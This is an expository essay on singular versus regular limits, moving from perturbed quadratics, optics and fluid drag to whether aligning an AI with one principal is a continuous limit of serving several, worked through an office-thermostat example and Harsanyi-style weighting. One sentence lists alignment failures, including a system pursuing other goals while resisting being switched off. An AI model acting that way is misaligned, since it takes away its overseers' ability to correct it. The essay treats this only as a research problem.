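# Singular limits and whether one principal is a continuous limit of many

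## What is a singular limit, and what is a principal?

A limit is what a quantity or system approaches as some parameter moves toward an extreme value. Often the system at the extreme matches what it was approaching. As a tap closes, for example, the flow shrinks toward zero, and a closed tap gives no flow. The physicist Michael Berry (2002) opened *Singular Limits* with a case where the two differ. Biting into an apple and finding a maggot is unpleasant. Finding half a maggot is worse, and finding a third is worse still, because a smaller remnant means that more of the maggot may have been eaten. By that reasoning, an apple with no maggot in it should be the worst of all, when in fact it is fine.

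If a fraction f of a maggot is left in an apple, the eater may have swallowed the rest, 1 − f. Any apple with a positive f, however small, had a maggot in it, and as f shrinks toward 0, the amount the eater may have swallowed approaches a whole maggot. But the apple at f = 0 never had a maggot, so the eater swallowed none. Berry calls this kind of limit singular, meaning that behavior at the limit differs in kind from behavior close to it. The tap is an example of a regular limit, where behavior at the limit equals what nearby behavior smoothly approaches.

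The distinction matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what the people behind them want. Most alignment research assumes a system that serves one person with one set of wishes. Real systems serve several people, so it is worth knowing whether the one-person case is a continuous limit of the many-person case, like the closed tap, or a singular one, like the clean apple.

### Two quadratic equations

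School algebra is enough to show the difference. Take two equations that each contain a small positive number ε:

x² + εx − 1 = 0

εx² + x − 1 = 0

At ε = 1 they are the same equation. As ε shrinks, they part ways.

| ε | Roots of x² + εx − 1 = 0 | Roots of εx² + x − 1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.951 and −1.051 | 0.916 and −10.916 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 and −1.005 | 0.990 and −100.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 and −1.0005 | 0.999 and −1,000.999 |
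| 0 | 1 and −1 | 1 only |

In the first equation, both roots approach finite values as ε goes to 0. Virtual Labs' *Perturbation method*, a teaching page, shows how to approximate them without the quadratic formula. Setting ε to 0 gives the roots 1 and −1. If a small ε moves each root by an amount proportional to ε, then x = ±1 + εx₁. Substituting this into the equation and discarding terms that contain ε² gives 2x₁ + 1 = 0 for either root, so x₁ = −1/2, and the roots are about 1 − ε/2 and −1 − ε/2. At ε = 0.01, the roots of x² − 1 = 0 are therefore off by about half a percent.

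At ε = 0 the second equation becomes x − 1 = 0, which has only one root. Ovenden and Wilson (2022) use the equation in their lecture notes, *Analytical Methods*, to show where the simple procedure breaks down. The procedure finds the root near 1, which is about 1 − ε, but misses the other, which is about −1/ε − 1. That root is about −101 when ε is 0.01 and about −1,001 when ε is 0.001. It tends to minus infinity as ε shrinks to 0, so it is missing at ε = 0. The term εx² can't be ignored at this root, even though ε is tiny, because x² is so large. At x = −101 the term is 0.01 × 10,201, or about 102, which is as large as the rest of the equation put together.

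More than one root can disappear in a singular limit. The equation εx⁵ − 16x + 1 = 0, an example from UConn's physics course notes *perturbation methods* (2025), has five roots for small positive ε but only one at ε = 0. The other four go to infinity as ε approaches 0.

The two quadratics are the same equation at ε = 1, so the same starting problem can have a regular limit along one path and a singular limit along another. Which limit it has depends on where the shrinking number ε appears in the equation, as Fillion and Corless (2022) point out with a similar pair in *Perturbation Theory*.

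Whether a limit is singular also depends on the quantity chosen. Multiplying the second equation by ε and writing X for εx gives X² + X − ε = 0, whose roots tend to 0 and −1 as ε goes to 0. Fillion and Corless describe this kind of change of variable as a common technique for singular problems, and they call the distinction between singular and regular slippery. Here x has a singular limit and εx has a regular one, so the distinction is manageable as long as anyone who calls a limit singular names the quantity.

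### Limiting behavior and behavior in the limit

In *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, the philosopher Robert Batterman (2004) compares "limiting behavior", which is what the solutions do as ε approaches 0, with "behavior in the limit", which is what they do when ε is exactly 0. The limit is regular if the two agree, and singular if the behavior in the limit has a fundamentally different character from the nearby solutions. The second quadratic has a singular limit because it has two roots as ε approaches 0, with one heading for minus infinity, but only one root when ε is 0.

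"Fundamentally different character" leaves room for judgment. Fillion and Corless quote a stricter test from a standard textbook by Bender and Orszag. The test is whether one can write the solution as a series in whole powers of ε (a constant, plus a multiple of ε, plus a multiple of ε², and so on) that works for at least some range of ε. The root near −1/ε fails because such a series has no 1/ε term.

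Batterman studies pairs of physical theories in which the older theory is supposed to be the limit of the newer one. Sometimes it is, and the limit is regular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* uses momentum as its model case. Special relativity multiplies the Newtonian value by 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the speed of the body and c is the speed of light. This factor is about 1.005 at a tenth of the speed of light and about 1.00005 at a hundredth, so Newton's formula is accurate enough for practical purposes at low speeds.

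Light behaves differently as its wavelength shrinks toward zero, where ray optics should take over. In ray optics, light travels in straight lines, and two equal flashlights make a wall twice as bright as one does. In wave optics, the heights of the waves add first, and the brightness is the square of the sum. If one flashlight alone gives a brightness of 1, the two together give anything from 0, where crests meet troughs, to 4, where crests meet crests, so the wall should carry a pattern of bright and dark stripes. In Berry's account, the stripes crowd together as the wavelength shrinks, but at every wavelength above zero they still run from 0 to 4 and never flatten into the even 2 that ray optics predicts.

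Nobody sees such stripes on a wall, because eyes and instruments average over many of them, the light mixes wavelengths, and the two flashlights are not in step. Thomas Young, who worked out the wave account about two centuries ago, told a critic that the stripes were there and that a hundred of them would not cover the point of a needle. The average brightness is 2, so it has a regular limit even though the fine pattern has a singular one, and only the average matters for lighting a room.

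The other standard case is a fluid whose viscosity, or internal friction, goes to zero. In 1752 Jean le Rond d'Alembert proved that an idealized fluid with no viscosity exerts no drag on a body moving through it at constant velocity. Yet air and water have very little viscosity and exert plenty of drag. Ludwig Prandtl found the explanation in 1904, and John Anderson retells it in Physics Today (2005). However low the viscosity, the fluid at the surface sticks to the body. The fluid's speed relative to the body climbs from zero at the surface to its full value across a thin boundary layer. Friction depends on how steeply the speed changes, so a tiny viscosity can still produce a large force there. The layer can also peel away from the rear of the body and leave a wake, which upsets the balance of pressure between front and back and adds more drag. Lowering the viscosity thins the layer, but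 the layer disappears only when the viscosity is exactly zero. Measurements give no sign that drag in real fluids approaches zero as viscosity falls.

### What this means for idealizations

Scientists routinely use idealizations, which Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues describe in *Infinite Idealizations in Science* as distortions or abstractions that enter theories and models. Their examples include point masses, isolated populations and perfectly rational agents. The fact that these things do not exist is not by itself an objection to using them. The textbook formula for a pendulum's period is exact only for vanishingly small swings, but its error is about 0.2 percent for a swing of ten degrees to either side.

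D'Alembert's frictionless fluid, however, exerts no drag, so an engineer who used it as a first approximation to the drag on a hull would be wrong by the entire drag. The same engineer could still use frictionless theory for the flow well away from the hull, as long as the boundary layer stays attached. A result found in a simplified case holds in nearby cases only if small departures from the simplified case have small effects on that result, so one has to check each result separately. Fillion and Corless consider it good practice in applied mathematics to ask what a slight disturbance would do to a model before judging whether the model fits a system. Knowing that the model's conclusions follow from its assumptions does not answer that question.

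Whether a small disturbance can be ignored can depend on how long it acts. One of their examples amounts to a spring whose stiffness drifts at a slow rate ε. The usual approximation, which starts from a spring of constant stiffness, works for a time on the order of 1/√ε, or about 100 units when ε is 0.0001. After that, the effects of the drift can become arbitrarily large.

Even a regular limit can lose structure that the limiting theory cannot recover. Clifford Hooker, in a review of Batterman's book *The Devil in the Details*, contrasts the pendulum with Newtonian mechanics. With the pendulum, one can put the larger angle and the weight of the arm back into the same analysis of forces and recover the exact law. Nothing added to Newton's picture of space and time will produce relativity, although the passage from relativity to Newton is smooth. Hooker calls Newtonian mechanics a degenerate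 idealization. Its numbers are reliable close to the limit, but it lacks some of the fuller theory's structure, which further study of Newtonian mechanics alone will not reveal.

### One principal and several

A principal is a person or organization whose wishes an AI system is meant to serve. The word comes from law and economics, where an agent acts for a principal, as a lawyer acts for a client. A company can be a principal if it has its own wishes for the system to carry out. Someone who is only affected by the system is not a principal. For example, an AI assistant drafting an email should respect the recipient's interests, but it does not work for the recipient.

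The one-principal assumption is that there is exactly one principal, a person or body with one consistent set of wishes. Formal work usually represents these wishes as a single utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how much the principal wants it. The ideal system takes whatever action scores highest. Alignment is then a problem between two parties. The principal may describe the wishes badly, or the system may learn the wrong ones, or it may learn the right ones and pursue something else, perhaps while resisting attempts to switch it off. All these problems can arise with one human and one machine, and they are already hard in that case, so it is reasonable to start there. But the assumption is an idealization, since a chatbot on a shop's website, for example, has to answer to the company that trained the model, the shop that deployed it and the customer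 who is typing.

Suppose an AI system controls the heating in an office where Ana, its only principal, works alone. Ana likes 20°C, and the system has to find that out and set the thermostat. Then Ben moves in as a second principal, and he likes 24°C.

The first addition is conflict. Between 20 and 24 degrees, every step that suits Ben better suits Ana worse. (Below 20 and above 24 they agree on which way to turn the dial, so the conflict has edges.)

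Next, the system needs a weight for each principal, which is the number that multiplies that principal's utility before the utilities are added. If each person's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from their preferred temperature, equal weights make 22 degrees the best setting, and a weight for Ana three times as large as Ben's makes it 21. When Ana was alone, her weight didn't affect the best setting, because tripling her utility still leaves it at 20. With two people, the best setting depends on the ratio of their weights, and someone has to choose that ratio because even complete information about what Ana and Ben like doesn't determine it.

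The two may bargain instead of accepting a weighted sum. Suppose either can block a setting, in which case the heating stays at 17 degrees. That is 3 degrees from Ana's ideal and 7 degrees from Ben's. Ben has more to lose if they fail to agree, so a negotiated temperature will tend to be closer to Ana's ideal. The outcome now depends on what happens without an agreement, which did not affect the setting when Ana was alone.

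Ana and Ben also have a reason to misreport. Suppose the system asks each of them for a preferred temperature and sets the room to the average. Honest answers give 22. If Ben says 28 while Ana stays honest, the average is 24, exactly what Ben wants. Ana can then say 16, which brings the room back to 22, but both reports are now false. When Ana was alone in the office, a false answer would only have got her the wrong temperature.

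Ben might have a thousandth of Ana's weight, or want 20.1 degrees instead of 24. If everything he adds shrinks along with his say or his difference from Ana, then results about one principal hold approximately for any system that serves mostly one, and the error is roughly as small as the departure from one principal. If something he adds does not shrink, a result that is exactly right for Ana alone can be badly wrong once Ben is included, even if his say or his difference from her is tiny. Both cases are possible, as with the two quadratics. The question is whether weighting, conflict, bargaining and misreporting fade gradually as several principals approach one, or stop only when exactly one is left. The answer may be different for weighting than for misreporting.

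## What would it mean for several principals to shrink to one?

A limit needs a quantity that can get arbitrarily close to an extreme, and the number of principals can't do that. When Ben moves out of the office, the number drops directly from two to one. To ask whether one principal is a singular limit of two, we need some other quantity that can shrink gradually.

### Five routes from two principals to one

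At least five quantities can shrink to zero while Ben stays in the office.

| What shrinks to zero | How it shrinks in the office | What remains at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's weight | The system multiplies Ben's utility by a smaller and smaller number | Ben has wishes, but they don't count |
| Ben's bargaining power | Ben gets a smaller and smaller share of what the two gain by agreeing | Ben gains nothing from an agreement, but may still be able to refuse one |
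| The difference between their wishes | Ben's preferred temperature moves from 24°C toward 20°C | Two people want the same thing |
| The difference between their beliefs | Ben's forecast of tomorrow's weather moves toward Ana's | Two people expect the same thing, though they may want different things |
| The distance from dictatorship | The setting follows Ana's choice in a growing share of cases | The setting always follows Ana's choice |

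The last row uses the definition of dictatorship from voting theory: a rule whose result always matches the vote of one particular person. One way to measure how far a rule is from dictatorship is to find the share of vote combinations in which the result goes against that person. If three people decide a yes-or-no question by majority, Ana loses only when both of the others oppose her, which happens in one combination in four. If she has ten colleagues and loses only when all of them oppose her, she loses in one combination in 1,024.

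Ben is still in the office at the end of every route, but his position is different each time. Whether a result is continuous may therefore depend on the route, so anyone who calls the one-principal case singular has to specify both the quantity and the route.

The third route is also how an organization comes to count as one principal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) treats an institution as a single stakeholder if it is aligned and organized enough internally for an AI system to model it as one human. The paper leaves open when that condition holds. Internal alignment and organization are matters of degree, and an organization can become less unified as well as more. For example, the paper describes how the creators of a powerful AI system might begin as one unified stakeholder and split once they see how much is at stake.

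Writers on AI have raised the question of a limit mostly in passing. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, comes fairly close to addressing it directly, treating principals as one of three axes along which misalignment can arise, alongside objectives and information. LaCroix predicts that difficulty follows a gradient, rising as systems become more general, spread more widely and affect more varied people. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is at the easy end, with a narrow target and few direct stakeholders. A gradient suggests gradual change, but LaCroix presents it as a structural claim, not a theorem, and it doesn't specifically address the step between one principal and two. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects that aligning one agent with one person is too narrow a goal, which could be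 true whether the limit is regular or singular. Most of the evidence on the question comes from economists, voting theorists and computer scientists who were working on other problems.

### Is the first step out of line?

The number of principals still matters because people join and leave. Since it is a whole number, we can ask whether the step from one to two follows the same pattern as later steps. LaCroix observes that the preferences people share shrink rapidly as principals are added. Suppose each principal would accept half of all possible policies, independently of the others. Then one principal accepts half of the policies, a quarter are acceptable to both of two principals, and an eighth are acceptable to all of three. Each added principal halves the set, so in this example the step from one to two is no different from the later ones.

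The number of firms in a market is a better-studied example. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and buyers will buy q units in total if the price is 100 − q. A single firm maximizes its profit by selling 50 units at a price of 50.

The effect of adding a second firm depends on how the two compete. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, each firm chooses a quantity and the price adjusts until everything sells. If a firm produces q units and its rivals produce R in total, it earns q(100 − R − q), which is highest at q = (100 − R)/2. If all n firms do this, each produces 100/(n + 1), and the price is also 100/(n + 1). Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that firms might choose prices instead, with every buyer buying from the cheapest firm.

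| Number of firms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price if firms choose quantities (Cournot) | 50 | 33 | 25 | 20 |
| Price if firms choose prices (Bertrand) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Cournot's model the second firm lowers the price by a third, the third firm by a quarter and the fourth by a fifth. The first drop is the largest, but it follows the same pattern as the rest. In Bertrand's model the second firm lowers the price all the way to zero, and additional firms have no further effect. If both firms charged 10, either could charge 9.99 and take all the customers, and the same incentive exists at any price above zero.

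But Bertrand's model also allows a gradual change from two firms to one. Suppose each unit costs the second firm c to make, while the first firm's cost is still zero. The first firm can keep every customer by charging just under c, so as c rises from 0 to 50, the price does too. Beyond that point the first firm charges 50, as it would if it were alone. The price therefore rises smoothly to the one-firm level as the second firm's cost increases, although it jumps to that level when the number of firms falls from two to one.

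In *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, Bresnahan and Reiss (1991) studied doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tire dealers in 202 isolated local markets, typically county seats in the western United States. Since they could rarely observe profits, they estimated how many residents a town needed to support one firm, two firms and so on. Two dentists would need twice as many residents as one if the second dentist left the profit on each patient unchanged, and more than twice as many if competition cut that profit.

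In the estimates that assume all firms have the same fixed costs, two dentists needed about three times the population that one did, or 51 percent more residents each. A third dentist raised the number of residents per dentist by another 10 percent, and the fourth and fifth hardly changed it. For druggists, the four successive increases were 68, 55, 16 and 9 percent. For plumbers, there was almost no increase at the second or third firm. Bresnahan and Reiss rejected equal fixed costs for every trade except plumbing, but found much the same pattern when they dropped the assumption.

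An increase in residents per firm could also mean that later firms have higher costs, so the two economists had an interviewer phone tire dealers and ask for prices. After adjusting for brand and quality, they found no detectable difference in price between towns with one dealer and towns with two. Prices were lower in towns with three, four or five dealers, and didn't differ detectably among those towns. They were lower still in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has many dealers.

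Firms are not principals, so these prices don't carry over to AI systems. But the markets show that the test can give either result, depending on how the parties interact, and that the large change may come when a third party is added, rather than a second.

### Norton's three cases

Once a continuous quantity is shrinking, we can compare the approach to the limit with the limit itself, as Batterman does. In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), the philosopher of science Norton makes this comparison more exact by distinguishing the limit property from the limit system. The limit property is the value that a property approaches along a sequence of systems. The limit system is the system at the extreme, if there is one.

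As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The ellipsoid approaches an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, for which the ratio is 2. The limit property doesn't match the limit system because an ellipsoid tapers along its whole length, however long it is, and the cylinder doesn't taper. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid gives an answer about 15 percent too low, and lengthening the ellipsoid doesn't remove the error.

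Suppose one instead cuts the sphere in half and inserts a longer and longer cylinder between the halves to make a capsule. The two round ends affect the ratio less as the capsule grows. The ratio is 2.12 when the cylinder has length 10 and 2.01 when it has length 100, and it approaches 2. The limit system is again the infinite cylinder, so this time the limit of the ratios equals the ratio of the limit system.

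Norton's remaining case has no limit system. As a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface area to its volume, 3/r for radius r, approaches 0. But an infinitely large sphere would consist of points infinitely far from its center, and no such points exist. So 0 closely approximates the ratio for very large spheres, although no sphere has a ratio of 0.

All three cases occur in the office. As Ben's weight falls to zero, the best temperature approaches 20, the same setting Ana gets alone, so property and system match. They differ on whether Ben can influence the setting, which he can do at every positive weight but not at zero. For the case without a limit system, give Ana and Ben equal weights and let Ben want 20 + d degrees. The best setting is 20 + d/2, so Ben wins half of the dispute however small d is, but at d = 0 there is no dispute.

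Norton holds that without a suitable limit system, scientists have only an approximation, an inexact description of the real systems. Strevens, in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, thinks this undervalues some good models. In a small population, chance affects how common a gene becomes. The effect shrinks as the population grows, and biologists say it vanishes in an infinite population. But if infinitely many animals carry one variant and infinitely many carry another, there is no definite fraction that carries either, so biologists can't get a model without chance by setting the population to infinity. According to Strevens, they get it by extrapolating from finite populations, and it still explains real evolution.

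Setting a number to its extreme value is different from extrapolating toward that value. Research that assumes one principal sets the number to one from the start, which doesn't settle whether extrapolating from several principals would lead to the same model.

### Value, action, property and method

*On emergence in gauge theories at the 't Hooft limit* (Bouatta and Butterfield, 2012) points out that each of Norton's cases concerns a single property, so the same systems can fall under different cases for different properties. For an AI system with several principals, at least four things may or may not be continuous: the value it achieves for them, the action it chooses, whether it has some yes-or-no property, and the method it needs.

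As one principal's weight falls to zero, the system's action can jump even though nothing changes for the remaining principal. Suppose Ben wants the blind next to his desk down and Ana doesn't care. The system lowers the blind as long as Ben has any weight, but at zero weight both positions are equally good, and the system may leave it up. The outcome for Ana can also jump while the action changes smoothly. Suppose she keeps a medicine in the office that spoils above 20 degrees, and Ben prefers a warmer room. A system that takes a weighted average of their preferred temperatures will move smoothly toward 20 as Ben's weight falls, but Ana still loses all of the medicine at 20.04 degrees.

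Full cooperation is a yes-or-no property of the assistance game, a model in which a robot tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing at the start what the human wants. With one human, the game is fully cooperative because both players have the same goal. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) extended the model to several humans in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* and noted that the game is then no longer fully cooperative, because the robot maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities while each human cares only about their own. In the office example, full cooperation ends as soon as Ben wants 20.001 degrees instead of 20.

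A yes-or-no property has no intermediate values, so if it changes at all it has to jump. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, illustrates this with a family of functions, one for each positive whole number N. Each function equals −1 to the left of x = −1/N and +1 to the right of x = 1/N, and rises in a straight line in between. None of these graphs has a break. As N goes to infinity the rise becomes steeper, and the limiting function jumps from −1 to +1 at x = 0. The graph therefore has a break only in the limit, yet the function for N = 1,000 already matches the limiting one everywhere except within a thousandth of zero. Butterfield concludes that the limit looks mysterious only if one considers the yes-or-no property and ignores the functions' values.

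This is a good reason not to infer a large practical change just because a property fails. But whether the property holds can still matter, because a proof that assumes full cooperation doesn't apply to a game that is almost fully cooperative, even if the proof's conclusion is still nearly true there.

The method a system needs can change in the same way. Fickinger and colleagues point out that existing methods for learning from people assume that their demonstrations reflect what they really want, but selfish people sharing one robot have a reason to misrepresent their wishes. If Ana and Ben disagree at all, the system needs a rule for combining their wishes to find an exact answer. Whether this matters to a designer depends on the accuracy required. If Ben wants 20.001 degrees and the two have equal weights, a system that ignores him misses the best setting by only 0.0005 degrees, so a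 method built for one principal will do.

### Which limit comes first?

Many systems have two quantities that can go to an extreme, and the result can depend on which goes first. Butterfield's functions also show this. If we fix N and let x shrink to zero, the value goes to 0, because every graph passes through zero there. If we instead fix a positive x and let N grow, the value becomes 1. This holds for every positive x, so the value stays at 1 when we then let x shrink to zero.

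Something similar can happen to Ben's influence. Let w be Ben's weight divided by Ana's. Suppose Ben is ill, so that a given distance from his preferred temperature causes him k times the discomfort it would cause Ana. The temperature that minimizes the weighted sum of their discomforts is

20 + 4wk/(1 + wk).

If w is 0.01, the best setting is 20.04 degrees when k is 1, 22 degrees when k is 100 and 23.96 degrees when k is 10,000. The setting returns to 20 as w goes to zero with k fixed. If w is instead fixed and positive, the setting approaches 24 as k grows without bound, and this limit stays at 24 if w then shrinks. We therefore can't safely conclude from a small weight that Ben hardly counts unless there is also a bound on how strongly he feels. Time can have the same effect as k, as it did for the spring with the drifting stiffness.

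### Ratios and differences

Whether the limit is regular can also depend on how one measures a loss. When w is 0.01 and k is 1, the best setting is 20.04 degrees. Ana's discomfort, measured as the square of the distance from 20, is about 0.0016, and it would be zero if she were alone. The difference between these two values goes to zero with Ben's weight, so by that measure the limit is regular. Their ratio is 0.0016 divided by 0, which is infinite for every positive weight, so by that measure the limit is not regular. If a draft also gives Ana 1 unit of discomfort at every temperature, the ratio becomes 1.0016 and approaches 1 as Ben's weight falls. Both measures then have a regular limit, even though the draft doesn't change Ana's disagreement with Ben.

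An approximation can also look better when its error is measured as a fraction of the total, because that fraction can go to zero as the total grows even if the error itself doesn't shrink. Norton's example is a colony of bacteria that biologists describe with a law of exponential growth. The law is always slightly wrong because it predicts fractions of a bacterium. An error of half a bacterium is 5 percent of a colony of ten, but 0.00005 percent of a colony of a million.

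Computer scientists face this choice when they judge algorithms that make a long series of decisions without seeing the future. Regret is the algorithm's total cost minus a benchmark cost, and the competitive ratio is the total cost divided by a benchmark cost. *A Tale of Two Metrics* (2015) proves that, even in very simple problems, no algorithm can shrink its average regret per decision to zero while keeping its competitive ratio below a fixed bound. The two measures also use different benchmarks, so the conflict doesn't come only from the difference between subtracting and dividing.

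Strevens thinks the right measure of closeness depends on what one wants to predict or explain, and that the choice is usually obvious. It probably is for Ana, who will notice degrees and not ratios. It is less obvious for a designer who doesn't know how much is at stake for each principal. A guarantee about differences may be worth little if the stakes are small, and a guarantee about ratios may permit an enormous loss if they are large.

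## Does a second principal's influence fade smoothly as its weight or bargaining power falls?

On the first two routes, Ben still wants 24 degrees, and only his weight or bargaining power falls. We assume that he and Ana agree on how likely every outcome is, because a fixed weight for each principal is no longer the right rule if their beliefs differ.

### Harsanyi's theorem

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) gives the standard argument for adding up weighted utilities. Suppose Ana and Ben each rank lotteries by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the AI system also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever Ana and Ben both are. Harsanyi proved that the system's utility function must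 then be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why using an example with two people and some fruit, and the same steps work for the office. Let each person's utility run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Write (a, b) for an outcome worth a to Ana and b to Ben, and S(a, b) for its value to the system, with S(0, 0) = 0 and S(1, 1) = 1.

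One coin toss gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. Another gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. In both, Ana has an even chance of getting a or 0, and Ben has an even chance of getting b or 0. Neither has a reason to prefer one toss to the other, so the system must be indifferent too, which means S(a, b) = S(a, 0) + S(0, b).

Ana is also indifferent between getting a for certain and having a probability a of getting 1. If Ben gets 0 either way, the system has to be indifferent as well, so S(a, 0) = a × S(1, 0). The same goes for Ben. Calling S(0, 1) w, and remembering that S(1, 1) = 1, we get S(a, b) = (1 − w)a + wb. In general, the system should choose the outcome that maximizes

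(1 − w)U₁ + wU₂,

where U₁ is Ana's utility and U₂ is Ben's. Here w is Ben's share of the total weight, so his weight divided by Ana's is w/(1 − w).

The theorem doesn't give a value for w. To get equal weights, *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) has to add a condition that swapping people's utilities makes no difference.

Whether w can be zero depends on how strictly the system defers to its principals. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives the result for three increasingly strict conditions. If the system only has to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever both principals are, a weight can even be negative. If it must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever both principals do, neither weight can be negative, but Ben's can still be zero. Strong Pareto also requires the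 system to prefer a lottery that one principal prefers and the other considers just as good. Ana's and Ben's weights must then both be positive, so Ben's can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

### Three menus

Each outcome's total, (1 − w)U₁ + wU₂, is a straight line in w from U₁ at w = 0 to U₂ at w = 1. The best achievable total at each w is the value of the highest line there. If U₁ and U₂ never differ by more than 10, changing w by 0.01 changes each outcome's total by at most 0.1, so the best total also changes by at most 0.1. The best total is therefore continuous in w, but the outcome that achieves it can change abruptly where two lines cross.

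The first of three example menus offers the utility pairs (10, 0) and (9, 8), with Ana's utility first and Ben's second. The second offers (10, 0) and (10, 5). The third offers any split of a good, such as computing time, in which Ben gets a share x and Ana gets the rest. Ben's utility is ln x and Ana's is ln(1 − x), so doubling a person's share always adds the same amount to their utility.

| w | Ben's utility from (10, 0) or (9, 8) | Ben's utility from (10, 0) or (10, 5) | Ben's share of the divisible good |
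|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 5 | 0 |

On the first menu, the two options' weighted totals are 10 − 10w and 9 − w, which are equal when Ben's weight w is 1/9. Above that weight Ben gets 8, and below it he gets nothing. More generally, if Ben's preferred option gives Ana c less and him g more, he needs a weight above c/(c + g) to get it. As long as c is positive, the choice at any weight below that threshold is already the same as at w = 0, so the limit there is regular.

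Even if each decision changes abruptly, the change over many decisions can be gradual, much as light and dark stripes average out. Suppose the system faces thousands of choices in which Ana would lose some fraction of what Ben would gain from his option, with the fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1. The system then chooses Ben's option in about 11 percent of them when w is 0.1, and in about 1 percent when w is 0.01.

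Ben's abrupt loss at 1/9 could be avoided without waste. A lottery that picks (9, 8) with probability p and (10, 0) otherwise gives Ana 10 − p and Ben 8p on average. No other lottery on this menu is better for one of them without being worse for the other, so a designer could lower p from 1 to 0 and let Ben's prospects fade smoothly. But the weighted sum never favours an intermediate p, and only at exactly w = 1/9 does it rank every p equally. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* lists doubts about whether a group's ranking should obey expected utility theory, including one that Peter Diamond raised in 1967. Diamond objected that a ranking that obeys the theory never prefers a lottery to the best of its prizes, even when a coin toss would be fairer.

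Without lotteries, there can be a compromise that the weighted sum never selects. Add (9.9, 0.5) to the first menu. Neither of the other two outcomes is at least as good for both people, but (9.9, 0.5) needs a w above 1/6 to beat (10, 0) and below about 0.107 to beat (9, 8), so no weight selects it. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, point out that this can happen whenever the set of options lacks a suitable convex shape. They also prove that switches like the one at w = 1/9 are exceptional. With two objectives, all the best options at a given ratio of weights have the same pair of utilities, except at a set of ratios that could be written as a list, possibly an infinite one. Their result covers only positive weights, so it doesn't apply at w = 0, where the second menu's problem arises.

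### Ties and shares

The second menu works like the blind next to Ben's desk. Ben gets 5 at any positive weight, but at w = 0 both outcomes score 10, so he might not get it. In Norton's terms, the limit property is 5, but the limit system doesn't guarantee it. The best total doesn't show this, because it is 10 − 5w and approaches 10 smoothly as w falls to 0.

The tie is also a counterexample to part of a published result about AI systems. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers a system that acts for two principals and looks for its Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those for which no alternative is better for one principal and no worse for the other. According to its lemma, these are exactly the policies that maximize a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, where a weight may be zero. But with zero weight for Ben, (10, 0) maximizes the sum and is not Pareto-optimal,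 because (10, 5) is better for Ben and no worse for Ana. Requiring both weights to be positive fixes the lemma in the paper's setting, where the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a polygon.

Exact ties are common enough to matter when one principal has no interest in a choice, but many apparent ties must be slightly off. Ben's outcome then depends as much on how close the tie is as on how small his weight w is. Suppose the second option is (10 − c, 5), where c is tiny. With w at 0.01, Ben still gets his 5 if c is below about 0.05. If c goes to zero first and then w does, he keeps the 5 however small w gets. If c stays fixed above zero while w goes to zero, he ends up with nothing.

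Ben's influence fades most smoothly with the third menu. The system maximizes (1 − w)ln(1 − x) + w ln x, and at the maximum a little more for Ben adds as much to his term as it takes from Ana's. This gives w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x), so x = w, and Ben's share equals his weight. His utility, ln w, goes to minus infinity as w falls to 0, but the system multiplies it by w. At w = 0.01 his utility is about −4.6 and contributes −0.046 to the total. As w falls, the total approaches 0, which is what Ana would get alone.

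Even when the good can be divided, Ben's share may not fade smoothly. If each person's utility is just the size of their share, the total is (1 − w)(1 − x) + wx, and Ana gets everything whenever w is below 1/2. If utility is the square root of the share, Ben gets w²/(w² + (1 − w)²), or about 1.2 percent of the good when w is 0.1. His share then fades smoothly, but much faster than his weight. With logarithmic utility, his share stays in line with his weight because the logarithm is very steep near zero, which makes the first small amount of the good worth a great deal to him.

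### A strict order of priority

Under a strict order of priority, the system first finds the options that are best for Ana and then uses Ben's wishes to choose among them. Some deployed assistants rank their principals in roughly this way. The rule gives (10, 0) on the first menu and (10, 5) on the second. Giving Ben a small positive weight produces the same two results, while giving him zero weight guarantees only the result on the first menu.

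The match with small weights holds for any menu that is closed and bounded, meaning roughly that it includes its edges and doesn't extend to infinity. The strict-priority choice is the best possible for Ana. If the weighted sum picks something else at any positive weight w, that option can't be better for her, so it must be at least as good for Ben as the strict-priority choice. As w shrinks to zero, the chosen option approaches one that is best for Ana, and no such option gives Ben more than strict priority does. So his utility approaches what strict priority gives him.

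*Lexicographic Descent* (2024) makes the same distinction between the limit of the objective and the limit of the choices, for a list of ranked rules. As the weights on the lower rules go to zero, the objective becomes the top rule alone, which usually leaves many solutions tied. But the solutions of the weighted problems approach only the tied solutions that the lower rules also favor, so the lower rules still affect the choice in the limit.

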